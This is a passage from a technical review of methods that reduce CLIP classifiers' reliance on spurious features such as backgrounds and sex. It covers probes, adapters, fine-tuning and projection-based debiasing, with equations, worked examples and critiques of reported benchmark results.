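$$(1-\alpha)\,u\cdot v_{\text{zs}} + \alpha\,u\cdot v_{\text{probe}} = u\cdot\big[(1-\alpha)v_{\text{zs}}+\alpha v_{\text{probe}}\big],$$

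so mixing the outputs is the same as mixing the weights. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the zero-shot classifier, and setting it to 1 gives the probe.

On CelebA with ResNet-50, the mixture reached 85.6% accuracy on the worst group, while its two components scored 74.0% and 11.9%. The mixture probably does better because its components err in opposite directions: the zero-shot classifier predicts "blond" too often, and the probe misses most blond men. Averaging their scores can correct the label of a dark-haired person whom the zero-shot classifier narrowly labels blond, or of a blond man whom the probe alone would miss. Much of this gain could come from a better threshold, without reducing the effect of sex on the score.

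Mixing had less effect on Waterbirds. With ResNet-50 it reached 49.8%, perhaps because both classifiers associate water with waterbirds, so averaging them cannot cancel the background effect. With ViT-L/14 the mixture scored the same as the probe, which would happen if validation had selected $\alpha = 1$.

### Project-Probe-Aggregate

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (PPA) also infers groups from a classifier's mistakes, but it trains a classifier specifically to make the right mistakes. Its first step removes the class directions from the image embeddings. If the rows of $Z$ are the text embeddings of the class names, the projection is

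$$\Pi = I - Z^\top(ZZ^\top)^{-1}Z.$$

PPA trains a linear classifier on $\Pi u$, with a correction for unequal class sizes. This classifier has less information about the class, so it should rely more on the background.

The supporting theory uses linear regression. Suppose that $\gamma$ is the weight on a spurious feature before the projection removes part of the intended features. Afterwards it is

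$$\gamma' = \gamma + \frac{r_s^\top r_o}{r_s^\top r_s},$$

where $r_s$ and $r_o$ are the parts of the spurious feature and of the removed contribution that the remaining features cannot predict. The weight increases if the two are positively correlated. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. The derivation assumes that the projection leaves the spurious feature intact, which may not hold for CLIP, because the class vectors themselves partly encode the background. The better evidence is the measured result. The biased classifier's mistakes included 80.4% of the worst Waterbirds group, and 44.3% of the pictures flagged as minority examples belonged to it, compared with 46.4% and 15.6% for zero-shot mistakes.

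The second step combines each class with "right" or "wrong", which makes four inferred groups for two classes. PPA trains a new linear layer on the original embeddings to predict these groups. If $h_g$ is the score for group $g$ and $\beta_g$ is the group's share of the training data, the loss for a picture in group $g$ is

$$-\log\frac{e^{h_g+\tau\log\beta_g}}{\sum_k e^{h_k+\tau\log\beta_k}}.$$

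Here $\tau$ is a setting close to 1, unrelated to CLIP's temperature. The added term accounts for the group sizes during training, so the weights don't need to encode them. PPA drops the term at test time, which removes the advantage of the large groups.

The third step adds the weight vectors of the two groups in each class, which gives an ordinary classifier with one vector per class. Averaging the vectors would give the same predictions, because every class has the same number of groups.

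*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (PPA) claims that this classifier minimises the average of the group error rates, but the proof has a mistake. The optimal rule adds the probabilities of the groups in each class, after correcting for group size, whereas PPA adds the logarithms of those corrected probabilities. Suppose the corrected probabilities are 0.58 and 0.02 for the two waterbird groups and 0.20 for each landbird group. Adding the probabilities gives 0.60 against 0.40, so the answer is "waterbird". Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.0116 against 0.04, so the answer becomes "landbird". The method may still work well, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

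PPA reached worst-group accuracies of 84.3% on Waterbirds and 91.1% on CelebA with ResNet-50, and 87.2% and 90.4% with ViT-L/14. It trains without group labels but uses them on validation data to select the model. The next table shows what each component contributes to worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50. MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors.

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
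|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 7.9% | 11.9% | 75.4% |
| Projection only | 54.4% | 29.4% | 86.2% |
| Correction for group sizes only | 81.6% | 70.0% | 89.2% |
| Both | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| Correction with true groups | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

On Waterbirds, the correction for group sizes accounts for most of the improvement. The projection adds only 2.7 points there, compared with 21.1 on CelebA. Using true groups instead of inferred ones adds at most 2.5 points, so the inferred groups are good enough for this purpose.

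The size of the improvement over zero-shot depends on the baseline. For the unmodified ResNet-50 on CelebA, *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (PPA) reports 55.0%, while Zhang and Ré report 74.0%, so the gain is either 36 points or 17. On MetaShift, the zero-shot ResNet scores 86.2% and PPA scores 90.8%, which match 56 and 59 correct answers on the 65 outdoor cats in the test set. PPA's lead over contrastive adapters, small networks that transform the embeddings, is only 0.6 points on Waterbirds and 1.1 on CelebA with ResNet-50.

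### Information in the embeddings and its use by the text prompts

A linear layer scores 84% on the worst Waterbirds group, so CLIP's embeddings must contain a direction that separates the birds fairly well on either background. Larger changes to the model hardly improved on this score. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* reports 83.4% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA with a two-layer network on top of CLIP, and 83.7% and 91.8% after fine-tuning the entire model.

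A successful refit doesn't show that a particular zero-shot CLIP prompt uses this direction. With ResNet-50, the class vectors from the text encoder gave between 36.6% and 54.2% on the same benchmark, depending on the study. The background can also be as easy to extract from embeddings as the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the Waterbirds task and trained ImageNet-pretrained networks to identify the background. Those networks reached 93.1% worst-group accuracy on scenes without birds, even though bird and background matched in 95% of their training pictures.

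The refit also uses thousands of labelled pictures that show which species count as waterbirds. A prompt lacks this information, so some of the improvement may come from a clearer definition of the class rather than from less reliance on the background.

### Retraining the last layer with text

Text can replace the balanced images if it produces similar embeddings. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) mapped text features into the embedding space of a faulty image classifier, then trained its last layer further on text alone. The repaired classifier's worst-group accuracy was comparable to or better than that of two methods that used validation images with group labels.

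*TLDR* (Park, Jeong and Moon, 2025) uses text written by a language model to retrain the last layer of general image classifiers. It uses CLIP to connect text and images, not as the model being corrected. The method first learns a linear map from CLIP's image embeddings to those of the faulty classifier. CLIP's text and image embeddings differ by a roughly constant vector, so the map must send this vector to zero to work for text as well.

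A language model then lists words for each class and each value of the spurious attribute, such as bird species and places. To represent a waterbird on land, the method averages the embedding of a sentence about a waterbird with that of a sentence about a land scene. This lets it produce the same number of examples for each group, and it trains the last layer on the mapped embeddings.

With a ResNet-50 trained on each benchmark, this method reached worst-group accuracies of 92.1% on Waterbirds and 85.4% on CelebA, close to DFR's original 92.9% and 88.3%. Park and colleagues report that it outperforms other last-layer methods that don't use a group-labelled training set. With a vision transformer, however, it scored 90.0% and 81.8%, below the 91.1% and 85.4% reached by versions of automatic feature reweighting, which gives extra weight to pictures on which the first classifier does poorly.

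Using text removes the need to collect images of rare groups, but someone must still be able to name the spurious attribute. Park and colleagues also used group labels on validation images to choose settings.

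## Experiments with contrastive adapters and fine-tuning

Zhang and Ré measured the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of images that share a class but come from different groups, such as a waterbird on land and a waterbird on water. Across CLIP encoders, lower similarity went with higher worst-group error. They then proposed training an adapter, a small network that transforms the image embeddings before the classifier compares them with the class vectors. The training brings embeddings of the same class closer together, whatever their group.

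A short calculation shows why distance could matter. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the embeddings of two such pictures, scaled to length one, and let $v = w_{\text{water}} - w_{\text{land}}$. Their scores differ by

$$|z\cdot v - z'\cdot v| \le \|z-z'\|\,\|v\|, \qquad \|z-z'\|^2 = 2 - 2\,z\cdot z'.$$

If two pictures are close together, their scores must be similar. But two pictures can also get the same score when they are far apart, if the direction between them is perpendicular to $v$. Groups that are far apart can therefore differ in accuracy, but they don't have to.

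Zhang and Ré also tried giving each test picture the class of the most similar training picture, without using prompts. With ResNet-50 embeddings, worst-group accuracy was 39.9% on Waterbirds and 19.4% on CelebA. The worst group on CelebA must be blond men, because such low accuracy in any other group would have raised the average error above 8.9%. The distance between embeddings explains only part of this result, since non-blond men outnumber blond men by 48 to 1 in the training set and so supply most of the candidates for nearest neighbour.

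### Why cross-entropy can leave the groups apart

The adapter has two layers of weights. With $u$ as the original embedding, it computes

$$f(u) = W_2^\top \max(0, W_1^\top u),$$

where $W_1$ reduces the 1,024 numbers of a ResNet-50 embedding to 128 and $W_2$ expands them to 1,024 again. A normalisation step sits between the layers. The class vectors still come from the text encoder and stay fixed.

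The usual loss for training an adapter is cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct class. It compares each picture with the class vectors but not with other pictures. On CelebA, an adapter can lower this loss the same way a linear probe can, by treating a man's face as evidence against blond hair.

With ResNet-50, an adapter trained this way reached 60.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but only 36.1% on CelebA, where the worst group must again be blond men. Zhang and Ré found that the training also failed to bring the CelebA groups closer together.

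### Contrastive adapting step by step

Zhang and Ré's alternative adds direct comparisons between pictures:

1. Compute the embeddings of all training pictures once, and make a provisional prediction for each, by default with the zero-shot classifier.
2. Take each picture with a wrong prediction as an anchor.
3. Draw $P$ positives at random from pictures of the same class with a correct prediction. These probably come from a different group.
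4. Find the anchor's nearest neighbours in other classes and draw $M$ negatives from them.
5. Update the adapter with a contrastive loss, which rewards similarity to the positives and penalises similarity to the negatives.
6. Update it again with cross-entropy, repeating wrongly predicted pictures until they are as numerous as the correctly predicted ones in each class.
7. Keep the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. This requires group labels there, although not on the training data.

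If $z_a$, $z_p$ and $z_m$ are the adapted embeddings of the anchor, a positive and a negative, the contrastive loss for one anchor is

$$-\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\log\frac{e^{z_a\cdot z_p/\tau}}{e^{z_a\cdot z_p/\tau}+\sum_m e^{z_a\cdot z_m/\tau}},$$

with $\tau = 0.1$. Suppose there is one positive and one negative, and a waterbird on land has similarity 0.5 with a waterbird on water and 0.6 with a landbird on land. The loss is $\log(1+e^{1})$, or 1.31. If training changes the similarities to 0.8 and 0.4, the loss falls to 0.02.

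The settings for the two main benchmarks, Waterbirds and CelebA, differ from this outline. Their provisional predictions came from sorting the pictures into two clusters, without class prompts. If the clusters follow the background, the "wrong" pictures will mostly be waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. This is plausible, because *Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) plotted CLIP's embeddings of Waterbirds and found that they separated backgrounds more clearly than birds. Zhang and Ré used the same predictions for their DFR comparisons, so the poor match that *Project-Probe-Aggregate* measured between zero-shot mistakes and rare groups may not explain those DFR scores.

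The nearest-neighbour search also has no effect on Waterbirds. Zhang and Ré list a setting of 4,096 neighbours, but the training set has only 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, so every picture of the other class is a candidate.

### Accuracy, size and data

Each cell gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in percent, from Zhang and Ré.

| Method | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
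|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.6 / 92.2 | 74.0 / 81.9 | 25.7 / 87.3 | 62.1 / 71.9 |
| Adapter, cross-entropy | 60.8 / 96.0 | 36.1 / 94.2 | 78.4 / 97.8 | 36.7 / 94.2 |
| Contrastive adapter | 83.7 / 89.4 | 90.0 / 90.7 | 86.9 / 96.2 | 84.6 / 90.4 |

Three other CLIP encoders also reached 80.7% to 83.1% on the worst Waterbirds group. A better threshold alone would not produce gains this large. By the earlier estimate, it would yield about 52% with the ResNet and 67% with the ViT. However, on CelebA the contrastive adapter beat the best DFR version with inferred groups by only 0.4 points with ResNet-50 and 0.9 with ViT-L/14.

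Zhang and Ré removed each loss in turn on Waterbirds. With ResNet-50, the resampled cross-entropy loss alone gave 56.3%, less than the ordinary adapter, and the contrastive loss alone gave 60.7%. Together they gave 83.7%. With ViT-B/32, the contrastive loss alone averaged 23.1% and varied widely across runs, with a standard deviation of 10.5 points.

This instability follows from the formula for the contrastive loss, which depends only on similarities between pictures. Rotating all the adapted embeddings together therefore leaves the loss unchanged. The class vectors stay fixed, so a rotation can place a well-separated cluster of waterbirds next to the vector for "landbird". Cross-entropy is needed to match the clusters with the right class names.

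The adapter has 263,424 parameters for CLIP's ResNet-50 and 197,632 for ViT-L/14. Zhang and Ré report these as 1.03% and 0.77% of the 25.6 million parameters in an ordinary ResNet-50, the network that rival methods retrain. They put the adapter at 0.1% to 0.3% of the size of the original CLIP models. The adapter has over a hundred times as many parameters as a two-class linear probe, which needs about 2,000 weights for ResNet-50 embeddings.

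To test the adapter with less data, Zhang and Ré shrank Waterbirds while keeping its group proportions. They compared the adapter with Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), which trains a whole ResNet-50 and uses a small set of group labels to infer the rest. With 100 training images, only one from the smallest group, the adapter's worst-group accuracy was 20.8 points above zero-shot CLIP's, while SSA's was 17.6 points below. With 250 images, the adapter led SSA by 25.9 points. Much of this advantage may come from CLIP's embeddings, since the SSA network was pretrained on ImageNet. A linear probe on the same 100 embeddings would have been a better test of the adapter itself.

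### Where ordinary training did better

The contrastive adapter had higher worst-group accuracy than zero-shot classification on all nine of Zhang and Ré's benchmarks, seven with CLIP and two with a language model, but simpler training methods often scored higher than the adapter. The table gives worst-group accuracies on image benchmarks without a planted spurious attribute.

| Benchmark and encoder | Linear probe | Adapter, cross-entropy | Contrastive adapter |
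|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17, ResNet-50 | 53.3% | 70.7% | 62.0% |
| Living-17, ViT-L/14 | 84.0% | 82.7% | 80.0% |
| Nonliving-26, ResNet-50 | 32.0% | 61.3% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-10.001, ResNet-50 | 44.0% | 68.2% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10.02, ResNet-50 | 51.3% | 68.8% | 60.7% |
| CIFAR-10.02, ViT-L/14 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 82.2% |

Zhang and Ré conclude that contrastive adapters suit data with spurious correlations and ordinary adapters suit data with balanced groups. Balance cannot fully explain the difference, because the groups in CIFAR-10.02 range from 431 to 4,039 images.

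The group-count formula for linear probes suggests a better explanation, because it depends on the ratio between classes for a given value of the attribute. CIFAR-10.02 combines two datasets with the same ten classes. If each class has roughly the same mix of the two sources, the source barely helps predict the class, so ordinary training has no shortcut to learn. Giving extra weight to misclassified images then corrects no imbalance and may distort the training data.

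### Changing CLIP's projection layers

Instead of adding a network, Yang and colleagues trained only CLIP's own projection layers, which map image and text features into the shared embedding space. For the ViT, the image projection alone turns 1,024 numbers into 768, so it has about 786,000 weights, four times as many as Zhang and Ré's adapter.

Ordinary CLIP fine-tuning uses the original matching loss, with captions made by inserting class names into 80 templates. Yang and colleagues added contrastive terms of four kinds:

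- An image class term pulls pictures of the same class together and pushes different classes apart.
- A language class term does the same for captions.
- A spurious image term pulls pictures from the same group together and pushes different groups apart. It needs a background label for each picture.
- A spurious language term does this with text, so it needs a name for the spurious attribute but no label for each picture.

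The spurious image term pushes waterbirds on land away from waterbirds on water, whereas Zhang and Ré's positives pull them together. Yang and colleagues combine the spurious image term with the image class term, which pulls the two groups together, so the net effect on the distance between them is unclear. The table gives Yang and colleagues' results on Waterbirds.

| Training | ResNet-50, worst / average | ViT-L/14 (336 pixels), worst / average |
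|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 / 90.8 | 34.0 / 88.5 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.4 / 93.5 | 58.1 / 96.8 |
| Group DRO | 73.7 / 83.3 | 90.8 / 94.1 |
| Ordinary CLIP loss | 77.1 / 81.3 | 89.7 / 97.2 |
| Both class terms and spurious language term | 77.5 / 84.7 | 89.7 / 97.1 |
| Both class terms and spurious image term | 77.5 / 83.2 | 90.5 / 96.9 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise gains of 23 and 32 points over cross-entropy training. With ResNet-50, the gain over ordinary CLIP fine-tuning is 0.4 points, or about nine more of the 2,255 landbirds on water classified correctly. Adding all four terms raised worst-group accuracy to 78.2%, only 1.1 points above the ordinary loss. The language version's average accuracy was 3.4 points higher with the ResNet, but was not higher with the ViT. The argument for the extra terms depends more on attribution maps, which estimate which parts of a picture a classifier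 uses.

Results on natural photographs were mixed. CLIP's ResNet-50 often mistook baby pacifiers for water bottles when no baby was in the picture, and its worst-group accuracy was 30.8%. Fine-tuning on these two classes raised that accuracy to 91.7% with the ordinary CLIP loss and to 96.2% with either cross-entropy or the new method. For can openers, the new method lowered worst-group accuracy from 75.0% to 68.0% or 72.0%, depending on the version. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the variety of can openers, the small number of examples, and metal parts that look like cans. With only 50 test pictures per class, a few pictures can account for differences of this size.

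You et al. trained only the image projection layer, without group labels on the training data. They first trained it with cross-entropy and collected the training images it misclassified. They then trained it to move the embeddings of these images towards both an estimated centre of their class and 16 correctly classified examples, and away from 16 images of other classes. A further loss compared images from the whole training set. On Waterbirds, removing this loss lowered worst-group accuracy with ResNet-50 from 76.9% to 69.7%.

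Choosing negatives at random worked as well as choosing the nearest ones (76.9% against 76.6%). This is consistent with Zhang and Ré's neighbour search, which excluded nothing on Waterbirds.

With the ResNet, the calibration reduced the gap partly by lowering accuracy on an easy group. Average accuracy on Waterbirds was 77.6%, 0.7 points above the worst group. No matter how the average weights the groups, accuracy on landbirds on land can be at most 80%, compared with 93% for Yang and colleagues' unmodified ResNet. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 73.7%, about the same as Zhang and Ré's zero-shot figure. The ViT results were much better, with worst-group accuracy of 88.2% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA, and average accuracy of 96.8% and 87.8%.

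These results look better when compared with You and colleagues' own run of the contrastive adapter, which reached only 69.9% on Waterbirds and 64.0% on CelebA with ResNet-50. They used a learning rate of 0.00001 for every method, a hundredth of Zhang and Ré's setting. An adapter that starts from random weights may still be undertrained after 100 passes with such small steps, so their run is weak evidence against the original scores.

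*Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) tunes prompts to learn the class and the spurious attribute in separate branches. It replaces background labels with inferred ones. During training, it projects features to remove directions that the branch classifiers use. It does this because features learned for the spurious attribute may still contain information about the class, so discarding them outright could remove useful evidence. Projection doesn't fully avoid this problem, because if the directions for "water" and "waterbird" overlap, removing one also removes part of the other.

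### Fine-tuning on a different dataset

All these methods train on the benchmark whose spurious correlation they are meant to fix. In *StarFT*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) instead fine-tuned CLIP's image and text encoders on ImageNet, then tested the model on Waterbirds with prompts. Ordinary contrastive fine-tuning lowered worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to 21.5%. The fine-tuned model was less accurate than the original for both landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. A threshold shift would have helped one of these groups and hurt the other, so the fine-tuned model must have relied more on the background.

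StarFT adds a penalty to prevent this. A language model suggests features that often mislead classifiers, such as backgrounds, and then specific examples, such as mountains or a beach. During fine-tuning, the method adds these to the captions, as in "a photo of a husky in the mountains". For each picture, let $\tilde q$ be the original CLIP model's probabilities over the altered captions and $q$ those of the model in training, both leaving out captions of the picture's true class. The penalty is the average of

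$$D_{\text{KL}}(\tilde q \,\|\, q) = \sum_j \tilde q_j \log\frac{\tilde q_j}{q_j},$$

which is zero when the two models agree. Its purpose is to stop ImageNet training from changing how strongly pictures match these backgrounds.

With this penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 40.2%, and average accuracy rose from 87.1% to 90.1%. Keeping the original model's responses can prevent new reliance on backgrounds, but it doesn't explain why accuracy improved over that model. Part of the gain may come from a threshold shift. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, moving the ViT's threshold by 0.4 standard deviations would raise accuracy on waterbirds on land by about 15 points and average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training set, by about 2.

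Kim and colleagues also used altered versions of ImageNet to test whether the choice of added words matters. Average accuracy was 60.6% without the penalty, 63.2% with plain class captions, 63.8% with random words added and 64.2% with the spurious words. Most of the gain on those tests comes from staying close to the original model. The comparison doesn't cover Waterbirds, where background words might matter more.

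### When an adapter is worth using instead of a probe

The case for using a contrastive adapter is clearest when a spurious attribute strongly predicts the class in the training data and the groups are unlabelled. Ordinary probes and ordinary adapters both did badly under these conditions on CelebA. When the attribute only weakly predicts the class, ordinary training is the better choice.

The adapter's advantage over a linear probe also depends on the encoder. With ResNet-50, an ordinary adapter beat a linear probe by 17 to 53 points on Waterbirds, CelebA, Living-17 and CIFAR-10.02. With ViT-L/14, it led by 12.5 points on Waterbirds and 8.4 on CelebA but was slightly behind on the other two. Zhang and Ré may have undertrained their probes. They tried three learning rates and used the largest for every dataset, so an even larger one might have worked better. CLIP's temperature also multiplies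 the adapter's scores by 100, which makes each training step more effective, and the probe has no such factor.

*Project-Probe-Aggregate*, a linear method that also infers the groups, scored higher than the contrastive adapter on the main benchmarks, Waterbirds and CelebA, with both encoders. When group labels are available, a linear layer with a correction for group sizes scores even higher on both benchmarks with ResNet-50. How training treats the rare groups therefore seems to matter more than the adapter's extra layer. With very few images, the adapter has beaten zero-shot CLIP, but no comparable result shows that it beats a carefully trained probe.

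## Removing a described spurious feature from the text embeddings

Chuang and colleagues proposed a correction that, unlike linear probes and adapters, doesn't need to learn from images. A user describes the unwanted feature in words, and a matrix computed from the embeddings of those words removes it from the class vectors, leaving the image embeddings unchanged.

The idea comes from research on word embeddings, which represent single words as vectors. According to Chuang and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues first used projection to remove gender bias from these vectors in 2016. They also replaced each set of words that differ only in gender with the set's average, so that any other word was equally far from every word in the set. Other researchers later extended projection to sentence embeddings. CLIP's class vectors are also sentence embeddings, so the same algebra applies.

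Gonen and Goldberg argued in 2019 that methods of this kind hide gender bias in word embeddings without removing it. Chuang and colleagues cite them for a related concern, that a few prompts may give a poor estimate of the direction to remove.

### Orthogonal projection

Let the columns of a matrix $A$ be the embeddings of prompts that describe the spurious attribute. For Waterbirds, Chuang and colleagues wrote eight prompts, four for land (a land background, a forest, a mountain, a wood) and four for water (a water background, an ocean, a beach, a port).

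To remove these features from a class vector $z$, find the combination $Ac$ of the columns that comes closest to $z$, and subtract it. At the closest point, the remainder is perpendicular to every column, so $A^\top(z - Ac) = 0$ and $c = (A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top z$. The remainder is therefore $P_0 z$, with

$$P_0 = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top.$$

The matrix $P_0$ is symmetric, so $u \cdot (P_0 w) = (P_0 u)\cdot w$ for any image embedding $u$ and class vector $w$. Editing the two class vectors therefore has the same effect on the scores as removing the described features from every image embedding, as long as the classifier doesn't rescale the vectors afterwards.

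Consider a two-dimensional example in which the first axis encodes the type of bird and the second the background, with positive values for waterbirds and water. The waterbird prompt has the embedding $(0.8, 0.6)$ and the landbird prompt has the negative of that vector, so a picture is classified as a waterbird if its inner product with $(0.8, 0.6)$ is positive. A waterbird on land at $(0.5, -0.87)$ scores $0.40 - 0.52 = -0.12$, so the classifier wrongly predicts "landbird". Removing the background axis changes the waterbird embedding to $(0.8, 0)$, which raises the score to 0.40 and corrects the prediction.

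Now suppose that the background prompts point along $(0.6, 0.8)$ instead of $(0, 1)$, because words such as "ocean" also suggest seabirds. The waterbird vector has an inner product of 0.96 with this direction. Subtracting 0.96 times the direction leaves

$$(0.8, 0.6) - 0.96\,(0.6, 0.8) = (0.224, -0.168).$$

The background component has changed sign, so water now counts against "waterbird". A waterbird on water at $(0.5, 0.87)$ scores $0.112 - 0.146 = -0.034$, so the classifier now mislabels a picture it previously classified correctly. In this example, the projection tolerates an error of up to about 30 degrees in the estimated direction, and $(0.6, 0.8)$ is off by 37 degrees.

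### Calibration with pairs of prompts

Chuang and colleagues therefore added pairs of prompts that name the same class with different values of the spurious attribute, such as "This is a picture of a landbird with land background" and the same sentence with "water background". After a good projection, the two should have nearly the same embedding. If $S$ is the set of pairs and $d_{ij} = z_i - z_j$ is the difference within a pair, the method looks for the matrix $P$ that minimises

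$$\|P - P_0\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\|P d_{ij}\|^2.$$

The first term keeps $P$ close to the plain projection, and the second shrinks the differences. Write $M$ for the average of $d_{ij}d_{ij}^\top$ over the pairs. Setting the derivative to zero gives $2(P - P_0) + 2\lambda PM = 0$, so

$$P^* = P_0\,(I + \lambda M)^{-1}.$$

The method requires no training. If the squared differences within pairs average $s$ along one of the main directions of $M$, the second factor multiplies the component along that direction by $1/(1+\lambda s)$. Chuang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1,000, which shrinks the component to an eleventh of its length when $s = 0.01$.

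With $P_0 = I$, only the calibration remains. Suppose the pairs in the example differ by $(0, 0.5)$. Then $s = 0.25$ on the background axis, calibration divides that coordinate by 251, and the waterbird vector becomes $(0.8, 0.002)$. The table gives the scores for all four kinds of picture, where a positive score means "waterbird".

| Picture | Original | True axis removed | Wrong direction removed | Calibration alone | Wrong direction removed, with calibration |
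|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | −0.12 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.92 | 0.40 | −0.03 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| Landbird on land | −0.92 | −0.40 | 0.03 | −0.40 | 0.08 |
| Landbird on water | 0.12 | −0.40 | −0.26 | −0.40 | −0.59 |

Calibration alone avoids the error because the two members of each pair share a class, so the bird type cancels out of their difference. It would fail as the projection does if the members differed along $(0.6, 0.8)$.

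The last column shows a weakness of the combined formula. $P^*$ shrinks the background part of a class vector before applying $P_0$, and a badly estimated $P_0$ puts some of the background back. Changing a picture's background by $d$ changes its score for class vector $w$ by $d^\top P w$. Keeping this change small for every class vector requires a small $P^\top d$, but the calibration loss makes $Pd$ small. The two are the same when $P_0 = I$, because $P$ is then symmetric, but not otherwise.

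### Measured gains on Waterbirds and CelebA

Each cell gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in percent, as Chuang and colleagues report them.

| Version | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, CelebA | ViT-L/14, Waterbirds | ViT-L/14, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 39.6 / 77.3 | 75.9 / 82.3 | 45.3 / 84.4 | 72.8 / 87.6 |
| Projection | 48.1 / 83.6 | 61.4 / 86.4 (?) | 61.4 / 86.4 (?) | 71.1 / 87.0 |
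| Calibration alone | 55.6 / 81.6 | 81.6 / 84.7 | not reported | not reported |
| Projection with calibration | 74.0 / 78.7 | 82.2 / 84.4 | 68.8 / 84.5 | 76.1 / 86.2 |

The two entries with question marks are identical, although they come from different encoders and datasets. One is probably a copying mistake, and the May 2023 version still contains both. The projection result for ResNet-50 on CelebA is therefore not safe to use, and the one for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds needs some caution. The calibration figures don't depend on either entry.

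On Waterbirds, the ResNet needed both the projection and the calibration. Adding the projection to the calibration did harm in the example, where the direction was wrong, so real background prompts evidently give a more accurate direction than that. On CelebA, calibration alone came within 0.6 points of the full method, and two pairs of prompts were enough. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to sex being easier to describe in a prompt than a background is.

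The ResNet's 74.0% on Waterbirds is hard to explain by a better decision threshold, which would yield only about 52% by the earlier bell-curve estimate. For ViT-L/14 the estimate was 67%, so a better threshold could explain almost all of its 68.8%. Both comparisons are rough because the estimates used Yang and colleagues' group accuracies, while Chuang and colleagues started from a somewhat different classifier.

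The pairs have to name the class as well as the spurious attribute. When Chuang and colleagues used pairs that mention only the attribute, the ResNet's worst-group accuracy fell from 74.0% to 57.5% on Waterbirds and from 82.2% to 52.8% on CelebA. The CelebA result is 23 points below the unmodified model's. The difference between a man and a woman in CLIP's text embeddings apparently depends on whether the sentence also mentions hair.

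Raising $\lambda$ from 200 to 1,000 increased the ResNet's worst-group accuracy from 71.8% to 74.0% on Waterbirds and from 80.7% to 82.2% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell from 80.8% to 78.7% on Waterbirds but rose slightly on CelebA. Nearly half of the reduction in the gap between average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds therefore came from the lower average.

Calibration lowered average accuracy by 4.9 points on Waterbirds with the ResNet and by 0.8 points on CelebA with the ViT, relative to plain projection. Compared with zero-shot CLIP, average accuracy fell only in the second case, by 1.4 points. *PRISM* mixes two baselines when it reports a 14.1-point drop for the ResNet on Waterbirds. It subtracts Chuang and colleagues' average from its own zero-shot figure of 92.8%, but their zero-shot average was 77.3%.

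On MetaShift's photographs of cats and dogs, *Project-Probe-Aggregate* reports that calibrated projection with ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 86.2%, the same as the unmodified model.

### Averaging over backgrounds

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, proposed a simpler baseline that has no matrix and no $\lambda$. They put each background prompt in front of each class prompt, embed the combined texts, and average over the backgrounds:

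$$w_y = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}} z_{(y,a)}.$$

Here $z_{(y,a)}$ is the embedding of the text for class $y$ and background $a$. Trager and colleagues call vectors obtained this way "ideal words", because they represent a concept without being the embedding of any actual word.

This is justified because embeddings of such combinations are often close to a sum, $z_{(y,a)} \approx z_0 + z_y + z_a$, in which the background terms $z_a$ add up to zero. Trager and colleagues prove that the sum is exact if and only if the class and the background are independent given any image, under the model's probabilities. Independence is a reasonable approximation if a viewer can identify the bird and the scene each without knowing the other.

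Even an exact sum doesn't guarantee an unbiased class vector, because $z_y$ may contain some background. In the two-dimensional example, if naming a background overrides the one that "waterbird" implies, the two combined prompts might embed as $(0.8, -0.6)$ for land and $(0.8, 0.6)$ for water, which average to $(0.8, 0)$, as intended. But if the named background adds to the implied one, they might embed as $(0.8, 0.1)$ and $(0.8, 1.1)$, which average to $(0.8, 0.6)$, the biased vector the method started with. Averaging therefore removes the bias only to the extent that an explicit background replaces the implied one.

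Trager and colleagues tested averaging with ViT-L/14 and the same class and background prompts as Chuang and colleagues. Worst-group accuracy was 64.6% on Waterbirds, 4.2 points below calibrated projection, and 83.9% on CelebA, 7.8 points above it.

Using group descriptions as separate prompts is much less effective. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* lists a classifier that compares each picture with prompts such as "a photo of a waterbird on land" and picks the best match. With ViT-L/14, its worst-group accuracy was 25.4% on Waterbirds and 66.9% on CelebA. If each embedding were exactly the sum of a bird term and a background term, picking the best-matching group would give the same class as averaging over the groups, because the background term would be the same for both birds. The large difference in accuracy suggests that the sums are only approximate, although the two papers also worded their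 prompts differently.

### Finding the background words in a set of images

Projection, calibration and averaging all require someone to name the spurious attribute. Ishizaki, Yamagami and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Calibration Approach to Knowledge-free Group Robust Classification*, replaced this person with a search through training images, which don't need labels. Their method, Spurious Subspace Mining, has four steps:

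1. Collect words that fit the images. One version extracts keywords from machine-written captions. The other takes nouns from Wikipedia and keeps those that most often match the images.
2. Embed the words and sort them into a few clusters. The sorting assumes that each word's embedding is a combination of a small number of others in the same cluster.
3. Choose the cluster whose span lies closest to the class vectors, on average.
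4. Use its words as the columns of $A$ and apply calibrated projection.

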